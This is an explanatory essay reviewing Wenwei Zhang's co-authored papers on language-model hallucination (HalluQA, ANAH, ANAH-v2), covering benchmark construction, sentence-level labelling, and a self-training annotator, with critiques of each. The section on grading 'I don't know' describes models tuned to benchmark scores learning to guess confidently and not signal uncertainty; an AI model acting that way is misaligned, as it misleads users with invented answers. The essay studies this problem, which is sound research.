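# What Wenwei Zhang's hallucination research argues about making language models truthful

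## The four papers and the case for a Chinese benchmark

Wenwei Zhang is a research scientist at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Between 2023 and 2025 he co-wrote four linked papers on hallucination in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A hallucination is a statement by a model that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. The papers cover, in order, testing models for hallucination in Chinese, labelling the false sentences in an answer, training a small model to do that labelling, and using its labels to make other models more accurate.

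According to Zhang's home page, he has led a post-training team for the InternLM family of language models since 2023. Post-training is what developers do to a model after its first long training on text. He lists scalable oversight among his interests, meaning ways to supervise models without having a person check every output. His earlier work was in computer vision. He gives no opinion on truthfulness on the page, so readers have to infer his position from papers he co-wrote, in which his role varies.

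*Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced HalluQA, a set of 450 questions in Chinese. *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) labelled answers sentence by sentence against encyclopedia text. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to do the labelling, and *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the labels to train a chat model. Ziwei Ji and Yuzhe Gu share first authorship of the two ANAH papers, and Gu is the sole first author of *Mask-DPO*. Zhang and Kai Chen are corresponding authors on all three. The HalluQA paper is a weaker guide to Zhang's own views than the other three. He is third of its eleven authors, Qinyuan Cheng of Fudan University led the work during an internship at the Shanghai laboratory, and Xipeng Qiu, also of Fudan, was the corresponding author.

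### Two kinds of falsehood

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a model on a very large collection of text, which teaches it only to continue text. This is called a pre-trained model. They then align it, which means training it further on example conversations, and often on people's ratings of answers, so that it responds the way users want. The result is a chat model. Some chat products are also retrieval-augmented, meaning they search for documents and give them to the model before it answers.

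Cheng and colleagues split hallucinations into two kinds and base their whole design on this distinction. An imitative falsehood repeats a misconception, myth or misleading premise that is common in human writing. When they asked Llama2-7B, a pre-trained model from Meta, what happens to your nose if you tell a lie, it answered that the nose grows longer. A factual error arises when a model lacks the knowledge it needs or confuses it. They propose alignment to reduce imitative falsehoods, and better pre-training or retrieval to reduce factual errors.

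Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans had already published a test for imitative falsehoods in 2022, TruthfulQA, with 817 questions in English. Early GPT-3 models did badly on it, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. By 2023, newer models scored higher and the larger ones no longer did worse. Cheng and colleagues reran TruthfulQA on Llama 2 and counted the answers that were both true and informative. Llama2-7B rose from 28.64% before alignment to 67.07% after it. The pre-trained 70B model reached only 37.21%, and its chat version 72.95%.

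They then looked at which questions' answers had changed. Alignment mostly corrected answers in which the pre-trained model had gone along with the question by forecasting the gold price, describing disagreements with an imaginary wife, or treating fairy tales as fact. Increasing model size corrected answers to questions that need background knowledge, such as why Scotland is part of England (a false premise) or whether Mother Teresa was alive when she became a saint. They concluded that alignment could deal with most of what TruthfulQA measures. Chat models still got facts wrong, but TruthfulQA has few questions that test for such errors and none specific to China.

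"Outdated" is a bit strong for TruthfulQA, because the best Llama 2 model scored 73% on it, which left room for improvement. The better criticism is that scores had come to depend heavily on alignment, and a developer could raise them a lot without giving the model any new knowledge.

### Building HalluQA

The team wrote 175 "misleading" questions using 20 patterns. They drew inspiration from the parts of TruthfulQA that alignment had improved most, and based the questions on Chinese history, customs, superstitions and legends. One is "What kind of tree is on the moon?" In legend it is an osmanthus, but the correct answer is that nobody has found plants there. The team put each draft question five times to GLM-130B, a pre-trained Chinese-English model, and kept the question if three of the five answers were imitative falsehoods.

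Another 69 "misleading-hard" questions drew on puzzles then popular on the Chinese internet for confusing chatbots, with ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) as the adversarial model. In one, the user asks whether to wish a grandfather a life of a hundred years at his hundredth birthday party. The sample wrong answer is a warm approval of the blessing, and the right answer is that he may not take it well because he is already a hundred.

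For the knowledge questions, the team hired ten graduate interns, all native speakers of Chinese. The interns tried each question five times on ChatGPT and five times on Puyu, an internal Chinese chat model, and kept it only if each model failed at least three times. This left about 1,000 questions, from which an expert chose 206. One is about the cause of the Battle of Yiling. The correct answer is the death of the general Guan Yu, and the sample wrong answer is the death of Zhuge Liang, a different figure from the same period. Every question comes with sample right and wrong answers and a supporting link or explanation.

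Marking 450 answers for every model by hand is slow, so the team used GPT-4 instead. Given the question, the correct sample answers and a list of rules, GPT-4 had to output yes or no to whether the answer contained a hallucination. It judged each answer five times, and the team took the majority verdict. This gave one label for the whole answer, which Ji and colleagues would replace the following year with a label for each sentence.

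To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers marked 600 answers themselves, 100 from each of six models, and agreed with it on 93.50%. Agreement was 93.33% when GPT-4 judged each answer once instead of five times, so voting made almost no difference. Agreement was generally higher on knowledge questions than on misleading ones, where a good answer may not resemble any of the samples. It was 97% on GPT-4's own answers, with no sign that GPT-4 favoured itself, but 86% on those of Baichuan's 53-billion-parameter chatbot.

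### What 24 models scored in 2023

Eighteen of the 24 models gave hallucination-free answers to fewer than half of the questions. Baidu's ERNIE-Bot came first with 69.33% and Baichuan2-53B second with 68.22%, a gap of five questions out of 450. GPT-4 and the human markers disagreed on about one in seven of the Baichuan answers they both marked, so the order of the top two models means little. All of these models are long out of date, and their scores are now useful mainly for the pattern they show.

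| Answers without hallucination, 2023 (%) | Misleading | Misleading-hard | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained models (average of 8) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 33.6 | 27.5 |
| Chat models (average of 12) | 61.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 | 40.2 |
| Retrieval-augmented chat models (average of 4) | 63.4 | 38.0 | 74.8 | 64.7 |
| ERNIE-Bot (retrieval-augmented) | 70.86 | 46.38 | 75.73 | 69.33 |
| GPT-4 (chat) | 76.00 | 57.97 | 32.04 | 53.11 |

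The averages are plain means of the scores that Cheng and colleagues list for each model. GPT-4, an American model, scored higher than every Chinese model on both types of misleading question, which covered Chinese legends and trick questions. It finished sixth only because it answered so few of the knowledge questions correctly.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the table as showing that alignment teaches models to see through misleading questions but makes them lose some knowledge, which they attribute to an "alignment tax". In their reading, retrieval then helps a great deal with knowledge but very little with misleading questions. The small effect on misleading questions makes sense, since a search for the tree on the moon will probably turn up the legend.

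These comparisons are all between different models, and the way the team chose its questions makes the results harder to interpret. They kept a misleading question when a pre-trained model failed it and a knowledge question when two chat models failed it. If models of the same type tend to make the same mistakes, that filter alone would lower pre-trained models' scores on misleading questions and chat models' scores on knowledge questions, which is the pattern in the table. The misleading questions also follow patterns on which alignment had already worked in English, so the choice of questions nearly guaranteed an improvement there.

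The team tested both the pre-trained and chat versions of seven models, which allows a cleaner comparison. All seven chat versions did better on misleading questions, often by a lot (Baichuan2-7B rose from 8.00% to 54.86%). On knowledge questions, five did worse (Baichuan2-13B fell from 45.63% to 32.04%) and the two Qwen models did slightly better. Only one of the seven improved on misleading-hard questions, where alignment had little effect. The benefit of alignment on ordinary misleading questions looks solid for models of that period, but the harm to knowledge is less certain because of the filter.

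The evidence on retrieval is thinner, because nobody ran the same model with and without it. The team collected answers from ERNIE-Bot and Baichuan2-53B through the models' public websites, without the worked examples that the other models received, and classed ChatGLM-Pro as retrieval-augmented because it could report recent sports results. Abab5.5-chat, which they classed as plain chat, scored 57.77% on knowledge, 25 points above the next best model in its class. The difference of almost 48 points between the two classes' averages is too large to dismiss, but we don't know how much of it came from retrieval.

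The filter also lowers the scores of particular models. GPT-3.5 scored only 19.42% on knowledge questions, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this is partly because they had used ChatGPT to pick them. GPT-4, from the same developer, may share some of the same gaps. It scored 32.04% on questions that two other chat models had already failed, and would probably have scored higher on a fair sample of questions about China.

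### How to grade "I don't know"

A model that declines to answer gets no credit on HalluQA unless the sample answers include a statement that the question has no answer. One such question is what all Chinese people eat at the winter solstice. Cheng and colleagues adopted this rule to compare models fairly, because they could not measure what each model knows. The rule makes some sense, since without it a model that refused every question would score 100%.

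But a refusal contains no false statement, so it is odd to count it as a hallucination. The published scores combine refusals with false answers, garbled text and replies that miss the question, so readers cannot tell how many of GPT-4's failures on knowledge questions were made-up answers rather than refusals.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading of this kind helps hallucination persist. They compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average and a blank earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. They imagine a Model A that signals when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is similar except that it always guesses. Model B gets the higher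 score, so developers who tune their models to such scores will move towards B. HalluQA uses this kind of grading for every question that has a definite answer.

They favour changing how answers are marked. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, recommended in a talk on the paper that post-training should penalise errors more than "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and a blank scores zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which beats a blank only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is three.

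Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize the general benchmarks that fill leaderboards, and they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can offset those. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. HalluQA is small, and developers probably tuned few models to it. Still, it is awkward for a hallucination test to contain the incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucination, and a separate column for refusals would have removed most of the problem.

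### Benchmarks beyond English

HalluQA had at least one Chinese predecessor, ChineseFactEval, also from 2023, which had 125 questions and needed people to mark every answer. HalluQA was larger, deliberately harder and cheap to run. The argument for such tests is that questions written for English speakers will not cover the osmanthus on the moon or the birthday blessing, so a developer who tests only in English will miss those failures.

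A statistical result from Kalai and colleagues gives another reason to expect more hallucination outside English. They show that when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least the share of those facts that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Details of Chinese history presumably appear rarely in mostly English training text, although Kalai and colleagues do not apply their result to this case. HalluQA can't show whether models hallucinate more in Chinese, because nobody asked the models its questions in both languages, but a later paper in the series did measure a gap between Chinese and English.

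Cheng and colleagues promised to release their data and code, and the three later papers point to a public repository. Open release lets other groups rerun a test, dispute an answer or use the questions for something new. In 2024, for example, Gu and colleagues used HalluQA to check how well their labelling model detects hallucinations. (Its 94.44% score is for detection accuracy and isn't comparable with the chatbot scores above.) But published questions can also end up in the training text of later models, which makes those models' scores less meaningful. Ji and colleagues wrote new questions for ANAH partly to avoid this. Nobody seems to have published HalluQA scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the test would still be difficult for them.

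Later Chinese tests are much bigger. *C-FAITH* (Xu Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Peking University, used a language model, Qwen-2-72B-Instruct, to write its questions from 1,399 documents in Chinese online encyclopedias and other databases. The model also wrote correct answers, false answers and a label for the type of error, and a second step removed items that broke the rules. When people checked samples of 300, they accepted 98.67% of the correct answers and 94.33% of the error labels. Without the second step, only 76.00% of the labels were right. The 60,702 entries include the same material in up to three formats: 16,713 open questions, 10,563 multiple-choice questions and 33,426 true-or-false items. On the open questions, GPT-4o hallucinated in 25.17% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 24.25%. This method scales better than writing questions by hand, but it loses the trick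 questions, because a question drawn from an encyclopedia article mostly tests for factual errors.

*Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared systems from China and the United States, 37 of them according to the Chinese edition, and found that models working in Chinese still had more trouble getting facts right than following their instructions and the text they were given. GPT-5 in its thinking mode came first in HKU Business School's published ranking, with 100 points for following instructions and the given text but only 72 for facts. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was the best Chinese entry, some way behind.

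Trick questions are also still a problem. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, found that confusing wording and false premises caused every model to hallucinate. This conflicts with the hope of Cheng and colleagues that alignment would resolve most misleading questions, though their own misleading-hard scores had already cast doubt on it. One of the models, Allam, gave factual hallucinations in 68.68% of cases, although it had performed about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on an earlier Arabic test.

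To compare languages directly, researchers need matching material in each. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) covers hallucination detection in several languages. In question answering, GPT-4o's accuracy on the type of error it detected best was 96.1% in English, 93.4% in Arabic and 89.6% in Hindi; on the type it detected worst, it was 74.4%, 71.5% and 67.4%. In *Poly-FEVER*, Hanzhi Zhang, Anjum and colleagues (2026) released 77,973 claims matched across 11 languages. Researchers can use it to test a model on the same claim in every language, but because it extends collections that began in English, it largely lacks the local legends and customs that Cheng and colleagues wanted to test.

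## Checking each sentence against a source document

If GPT-4 marks a five-sentence answer to a HalluQA question as containing a hallucination, a developer learns that something in it is wrong, but not which sentence, why, or how to correct it. Ji and colleagues made this criticism of hallucination tests in general and built ANAH ("analytical annotation of hallucinations") in response. Each sentence in ANAH has a label, a quotation from a reference document and, where necessary, a correction.

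Later research gives another reason to check each sentence separately. People can be too lenient when they judge a whole text. Huajian Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They had five language models score every sentence, then compared the human verdicts with each summary's lowest sentence score and with its average. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right. The researchers also checked by hand 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

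### Building ANAH

Ji and colleagues started with about 800 topics (people, events, places and things) and favoured those that appear often in books. For each topic they found a reference document in Wikipedia, Encyclopaedia Britannica or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. Developers commonly train models on these sources, so the models had probably seen the right answers. The team then used language models to write questions that could be answered fully from the document, and used GPT-4 to pick the best three for each topic.

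Each question has two answers. GPT-3.5 wrote one using the source document, and an early version of InternLM-7B, a small model from the Shanghai laboratory, wrote the other without it. The team wanted a good answer and a poor one so it could test labelling on both.

GPT-4 drafted the labels. For each sentence, a search step picked out the most relevant stretch of the document, about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in English and 540 in Chinese. GPT-4 quoted the relevant part, chose a label and suggested a correction. If the search found no support, GPT-4 tried again with a stretch six times as long. Undergraduates then corrected the drafts, experienced annotators reviewed their work, and specialists accepted it or sent it back. Ji and colleagues estimated the human labour at about 20 minutes per answer, which is why they wanted drafts. The final set has 12,188 labelled sentences in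 4,398 answers, slightly more than half of them in English.

There are four labels. "No hallucination" means that the sentence agrees with the document, "contradictory" that it conflicts with the document, and "unverifiable" that the document offers no support for it. "No fact" is for sentences with nothing to check. One answer in the data responds to a question about Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics:

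| Sentence (paraphrased) | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Khayyam was a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry. | No hallucination | None |
| He wrote "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle", a major work of geometry. | Contradictory | Change the title to "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" |
| He is also known for his work on the theory of numbers and on the decimal system. | Unverifiable | Delete the part about the decimal system |
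| I hope this helps. | No fact | None |

This is far more useful than a single verdict that the model hallucinates. The distinction between the two hallucination labels isn't always clear, though. In the document, Khayyam's surviving works "include" three titles. That wording doesn't rule out a fourth, so "unverifiable" would fit the second sentence at least as well.

### How well trained annotators did

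The team trained InternLM2 models as annotators on most of the data and kept about 1,560 sentences for testing. A generative annotator writes out the quotation, label and correction, as GPT-4 did, while a discriminative annotator only picks one of the four labels. Training raised the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter generative annotator from 63.17% to 81.01%, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4.

The annotators did much better with the source document. On topics absent from the training data, the 20B generative annotator scored 80.21% with the document and 59.51% without it. A program that labelled every sentence "No hallucination" would score about 57%, because that was the right label for 889 of the test sentences. The discriminative annotator's score fell less, from 72.10% to 63.75%. The generative annotator had learned to begin by quoting a document, so some of its larger drop may come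 from the unfamiliar set-up rather than a lack of knowledge. Even so, models of this size clearly couldn't check sentences reliably from memory.

The 20B generative annotator's overall accuracy of 81% also overstates how well it did on the clearest falsehoods. Of the 181 contradictory sentences in the test set, it labelled 100 correctly, called 32 unverifiable and passed the other 49 as fine. The 81% comes largely from the many sentences with nothing wrong in them. If contradictory and unverifiable sentences are counted together as hallucinations, it caught 505 of 646, or 78%. That is good enough to compare models in bulk, but anyone using it to correct individual answers would miss more than a fifth of the hallucinated sentences.

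### Do hallucinations accumulate?

Ji and colleagues say their data confirm that hallucinations accumulate, meaning that one makes others more likely later in the same answer. This is plausible because a model generates each new sentence based on what it has already written. In English, 58.51% of sentences were hallucinated when an earlier sentence in the answer was hallucinated, compared with 14.61% when no earlier sentence was. The Chinese figures were 52.54% and 17.2%.

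The problem is that the data mix answers from a reliable model with answers from an unreliable one. In English, 8.83% of GPT-3.5's sentences were hallucinated, compared with 57.01% of InternLM-7B's. (The paper's prose mistakenly reverses this comparison, but its table is correct.) An early hallucination therefore strongly suggests that InternLM-7B wrote the answer, in which case the next sentence is likely to be hallucinated anyway.

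A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much this matters. Suppose that each source wrote half the answers and that every sentence goes wrong independently, at its source's usual rate, so that there is no accumulation at all. The chance of at least one hallucination in the first two sentences is 1 − 0.9117², or 16.9%, for GPT-3.5 and 1 − 0.4299², or 81.5%, for InternLM-7B. Among answers with such an early hallucination, the share of third sentences that are hallucinated is

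(0.169 × 0.088 + 0.815 × 0.570) / (0.169 + 0.815) ≈ 49%

and among answers without one it is

(0.831 × 0.088 + 0.185 × 0.570) / (0.831 + 0.185) ≈ 18%.

So a gap of about 31 points appears with no accumulation, compared with the 44 points that Ji and colleagues reported. The same calculation for Chinese gives 51% and 31%, so mixing explains less of the gap there. Something besides mixing must link the errors within an answer, but it need not be accumulation, since a model that knows little about an obscure topic will probably make mistakes throughout. Separate figures for each source would have been a better test, and the team had the data for them.

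Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies, then put an error into the first sentence and let the model continue from there. The facts after the altered sentence were 91.17% correct, against 90.79% after the original one. Accuracy did fall when the model had to write at length on one topic, and they concluded that the model was running out of things it knew well. But the test was mild. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth, and not much else in a biography depends on that.

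Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one, and had the models continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. In their control, substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the drop is not strong evidence for accumulation. The original mistake did affect what followed, but apparently not because it was false.

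The best evidence that errors accumulate comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which controlled for topic difficulty by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. An unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. Using a stronger model to guide word choice after an error removed 35% to 74% of later unsupported claims. Some accumulation is probably real, but much weaker than the factor of four that ANAH's English figures imply.

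### GPT-4's influence on the human labels

The human annotators in ANAH edited GPT-4's drafts, and people who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it. GPT-4's drafts agreed with the final labels 86.97% of the time, and Ji and colleagues report the same figure as GPT-4's accuracy when they compare it with their own annotator models. GPT-4's score therefore measures how often people kept its labels, which makes GPT-4 look more accurate than it is. A model trained on the final labels may also have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

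Gu and colleagues later conceded that people tended not to change the drafts, which they gave as the reason GPT-4's quotations matched the final ones so closely. They preferred to compare models on label accuracy. But people edited the labels from the same drafts, so label accuracy has the same problem, and the extra check Gu and colleagues added covers only the quotations.

Experiments elsewhere suggest that the effect can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people tag themes in community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people adopted them often enough to change the overall pattern of tags. The model then scored significantly better when it was evaluated against those tags.

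Tagging themes is more subjective than checking a sentence against an encyclopedia, but *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a similar problem in an objective task, checking tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. People left more errors uncorrected when they had to supply a correction for each one they reported. ANAH's annotators also had to suggest a revision for every hallucination they labelled. The rounds of review must have caught some of what they missed. The ANAH paper doesn't include a sample labelled from scratch, which the team would have needed to find out how many errors remained.

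### The limits of one document

In ANAH, a sentence is "unverifiable" if the reference document doesn't support it, so it may still be true. This affects the headline hallucination rates, because more than half of InternLM-7B's hallucinated sentences in English had this label. In one case, an answer listed epilepsy and migraines as conditions that can cause people to hallucinate. GPT-4 accepted it, but the human annotator marked it unverifiable and deleted "and migraines" because the document mentioned only epilepsy. Migraines can cause visual hallucinations, so the correction removed a true statement.

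Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) defend this way of checking in *FActScore*. They argue that because sources disagree, it makes more sense to ask whether a source the user trusts supports a statement than whether the statement is true in an absolute sense. Their method for scoring long answers, also called FActScore, splits an answer into single facts and calculates the percentage that the chosen source supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3% when they tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source.

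To measure what a single page misses, Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 facts from such biographies with the whole internet available. FActScore's automatic version, which relied on one Wikipedia page, agreed with the majority verdict on 69.97% of the facts. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which runs a Google search on any fact that Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed on 89.31%. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for instance, FActScore rejected the correct statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

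This should affect ANAH less, because the document can fully answer its questions. The risk is mainly in the extra details a model adds. A model that adds true but obscure facts will look worse on ANAH than one that sticks to what the encyclopedia covers.

### Sentences or single facts?

Min and colleagues split answers into single facts because a sentence often contains several. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The third sentence about Khayyam, for example, is marked unverifiable because of its claim about the decimal system, even though the document discusses his work on the concept of number. Labeling whole sentences this way treats a sentence with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented.

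Checkers can also miss errors in long sentences. Huajian Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis within sentences and found the same leniency, with people approving some sentences that contained an unsupported claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model made a similar mistake. When a statement with several parts was not split up, the model tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them.

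However, splitting sentences into separate facts also introduces errors. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One existing method splits this into several facts, including "France has population of 64.5 million", which loses both the date and the exclusion. Another keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year would make the entire claim count as false. The paper's method attaches the date and the exclusion to the main fact and scores each part separately. On ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the first method and 9.0 for the second, which is a small improvement for the added complexity.

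Faulty splits may do little harm when the splitting is careful. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about animal health, includes a hand check of 120 splits. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average across the whole sample. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim into finer units improves the final verdict when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable label. With looser evidence or noisy labels, splitting made no difference or made the verdict worse.

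Splitting sentences into smaller units also adds work, because each unit needs its own check. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares both units on one of its tasks and chooses sentences, because splitting them takes much more computing. *MedSNIP* (2026), a medical test, makes a sensible compromise by treating each sentence as one unit by default and splitting only clear lists, such as a drug's side effects.

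Working with whole sentences was therefore a reasonable choice for a team that wanted to label text in bulk. ANAH's corrections recover some of the detail this loses, because they specify the exact words to change or delete. But the annotator in ANAH-v2 no longer writes corrections, so if one clause is bad, the whole sentence counts as bad.

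## Training a small model to label hallucinations at scale

ANAH's labelling method is too slow for a large dataset. Gu and colleagues wanted labels for 196,930 answers, and estimated that having GPT-4 draft them and people correct them would cost $177,237 and take 65,643 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Instead they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, ANAH-v2, to do the labelling. That took about 100 hours on 32 graphics processors and cost $4,128.

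The automatic method is far cheaper, even allowing for what the two prices leave out. The lower price excludes the human-labelled ANAH data that the model learned from first, which cost about $4,000 and took almost 1,500 hours at the same rates (90 cents and 20 minutes per answer). The higher price comes to $2.70 per hour of labour, so it probably excludes most of the annotators' pay.

ANAH-v2 describes this as scalable oversight because people label only a small starting set. The term often refers to the harder problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors. Its small labeling model does check answers from models ten times its size, but it has an encyclopedia page to check them against. The method therefore helps much more with the volume of text than with questions that no reference document settles.

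### Three steps and 32 votes

The annotator receives a question, one sentence of an answer and the reference document. It decides whether the sentence contains a checkable fact. If so, it picks out the relevant parts of the document, compares the sentence with them and chooses one of ANAH's labels: no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable.

ANAH's annotators did all of this in a single step. Gu and colleagues credit the separate steps for the new annotator's 84.85% accuracy when trained on the same data, compared with 81.01% for ANAH's much larger 20-billion-parameter model. Their figures suggest the steps contributed less than that, because the 84.85% also depends on voting. Without voting, the new annotator scored 81.67%, not far above the 79.92% of ANAH's 7-billion-parameter model.

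The annotator votes by labeling each sentence 32 times, with some randomness in its word choice, and taking the most common label. A program then compares the passages quoted in the samples with that label and keeps the one most similar, on average, to the others.

A simplified example uses five samples instead of 32 for the sentence in which a model credited Omar Khayyam with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". Three label it contradictory, one unverifiable and one no hallucination, so "contradictory" wins. The three winning samples quote passages A, B and C. If the similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C, each passage's average similarity to the other two is 0.75 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.65 for C. The program keeps B because it has the highest average, and the label and passage B become a training example.

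Gu and colleagues present the whole loop as a case of expectation-maximization, a statistical method for problems with two unknowns that depend on each other. Here the unknowns are the correct labels and the annotator's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Correct labels would make it easy to train a good annotator, and a good annotator would make it easy to get correct labels. The method starts with a rough annotator and alternates between two steps:

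- In the expectation step, the current annotator estimates a label and passage, *y*\*, for each input *x*.
- In the maximization step, training looks for the parameters *θ* that make those estimates as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of log *p*(*y*\* | *x*, *θ*).

ANAH-v2 lacks the guarantee, found in the textbook version of this method, that no round makes the model fit the data worse. This is because it keeps only the winning label instead of a probability for each possible label, and its dataset grows between rounds. Even a perfect fit would only mean that the annotator agreed with its own earlier labels. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its starting point and that they can't claim to have found the best solution.

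### From 12,188 sentences to 822,520

| Stage | New material | Topics | Labelled sentences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ANAH's human-corrected labels | 800 | 12,188 | 84.85 |
| 2 | Answers from 13 more models to the same questions | 800 | 209,241 | 88.18 |
| 3 | New topics and questions | 3,172 | 822,520 | 89.55 |

In the second stage, 13 openly available models answered ANAH's questions, both with and without the reference document, and the first annotator labelled their answers. In the third stage, the team added topics that appear often in books, and the second annotator did the labelling. In both stages, the team trained a new annotator on the old and new labels together. When they instead further trained the previous annotator on only the new labels, the final accuracy was 86.52%. By the end, a person had checked the labels for only 1.5% of the sentences.

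The most informative experiment used the first annotator to label all the new material. The final accuracy was 86.36%, lower than the 88.18% that stage 2 had reached with a quarter of the data. Adding about 600,000 sentences with weaker labels had made the annotator less accurate. This result supports upgrading the annotator between stages and shows how easily errors in the labels pass into the next model.

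### The lead over GPT-4

ANAH-v2's accuracy was 89.55%, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4. Gu and colleagues emphasize that a small model beat a large one, but the lead is small. The test set probably had 660 sentences, because every accuracy they report for ANAH-v2, as well as GPT-4's, corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 660. If so, ANAH-v2 labelled 591 correctly and GPT-4 574, and chance could plausibly explain a gap of 17. ANAH-v2's score also relied on 32 votes per sentence. With a single attempt, which is presumably what GPT-4 had, it scored 88.03%, a lead of only seven sentences.

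Errors in the test labels could matter as much as chance. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. ANAH-v2's lead amounts to 2.6% of its test sentences. Label errors could make that lead look larger or smaller than it really is. People made the ANAH labels by correcting GPT-4's drafts, which favours GPT-4.

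The training and test data may also overlap. Gu and colleagues say they kept the test sentences out of the first stage. But in the second stage they collected new answers to ANAH's existing questions, and if the test questions were among them, the later annotators trained on questions and documents that also appear in the test.

A bigger worry is that voting can't correct a mistake the annotator makes consistently. Suppose there are only two possible labels and 33 independent votes, to avoid ties. If the annotator has a 60% chance of labelling a particular sentence correctly, the majority will be right about 88% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only about 12% of the time. Voting removes random errors but makes systematic ones more likely, and the next annotator then learns them as correct labels.

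Gu and colleagues concede that the remaining errors could affect the final annotator. They argue that their measurements are reliable because the annotators from all three stages agree on which models hallucinate least. But each annotator learned from the previous one's labels, so they would probably agree even if they all made the same errors.

### Tests on other datasets

The annotator also did well on other teams' data. HaluEval is a collection of right answers and deliberately false ones written by ChatGPT. On its question-answering part, ANAH-v2 judged 81.54% of answers correctly without training on HaluEval, compared with 80.70% for KnowHalu, the best earlier method, and 65.05% for GPT-4. On the HalluQA questions that come with a reference text, ANAH-v2 scored 94.44% and GPT-4 scored 62.81%.

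The first annotator already had most of this ability. Trained on 12,188 sentences, it scored 79.85% on HaluEval and 91.74% on HalluQA. Training on another 800,000 sentences raised each score by less than three points.

HaluEval is also a weak guide to how well a detector finds real mistakes. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detection, warn that a detector that catches errors produced on request may not catch the ones models make naturally. ANAH-v2 also no longer holds the record, since Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, report an F1 score of 0.97 for a small classifier on the same part of HaluEval. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms in one number, with 1 as a perfect score. But their classifier was trained on HaluEval, and Belikova and Rykov note that such training often raises a detector's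 scores on familiar data while making it work less well on other data. ANAH-v2's lower score is arguably better evidence of a general skill.

### Choosing the best of 36 answers

Gu and colleagues then used the annotator to improve answers. A model wrote 36 answers to each HaluEval question, and the annotator selected the one with the smallest share of hallucinated sentences. The natural language inference score, an automatic estimate of whether one text supports another, rose from 25.00 to 37.01 for InternLM2-7B and from 31.25 to 36.03 for Llama2-7B. (The paper's text attributes the first result to the wrong model.) Three other measures rose by less than three points each.

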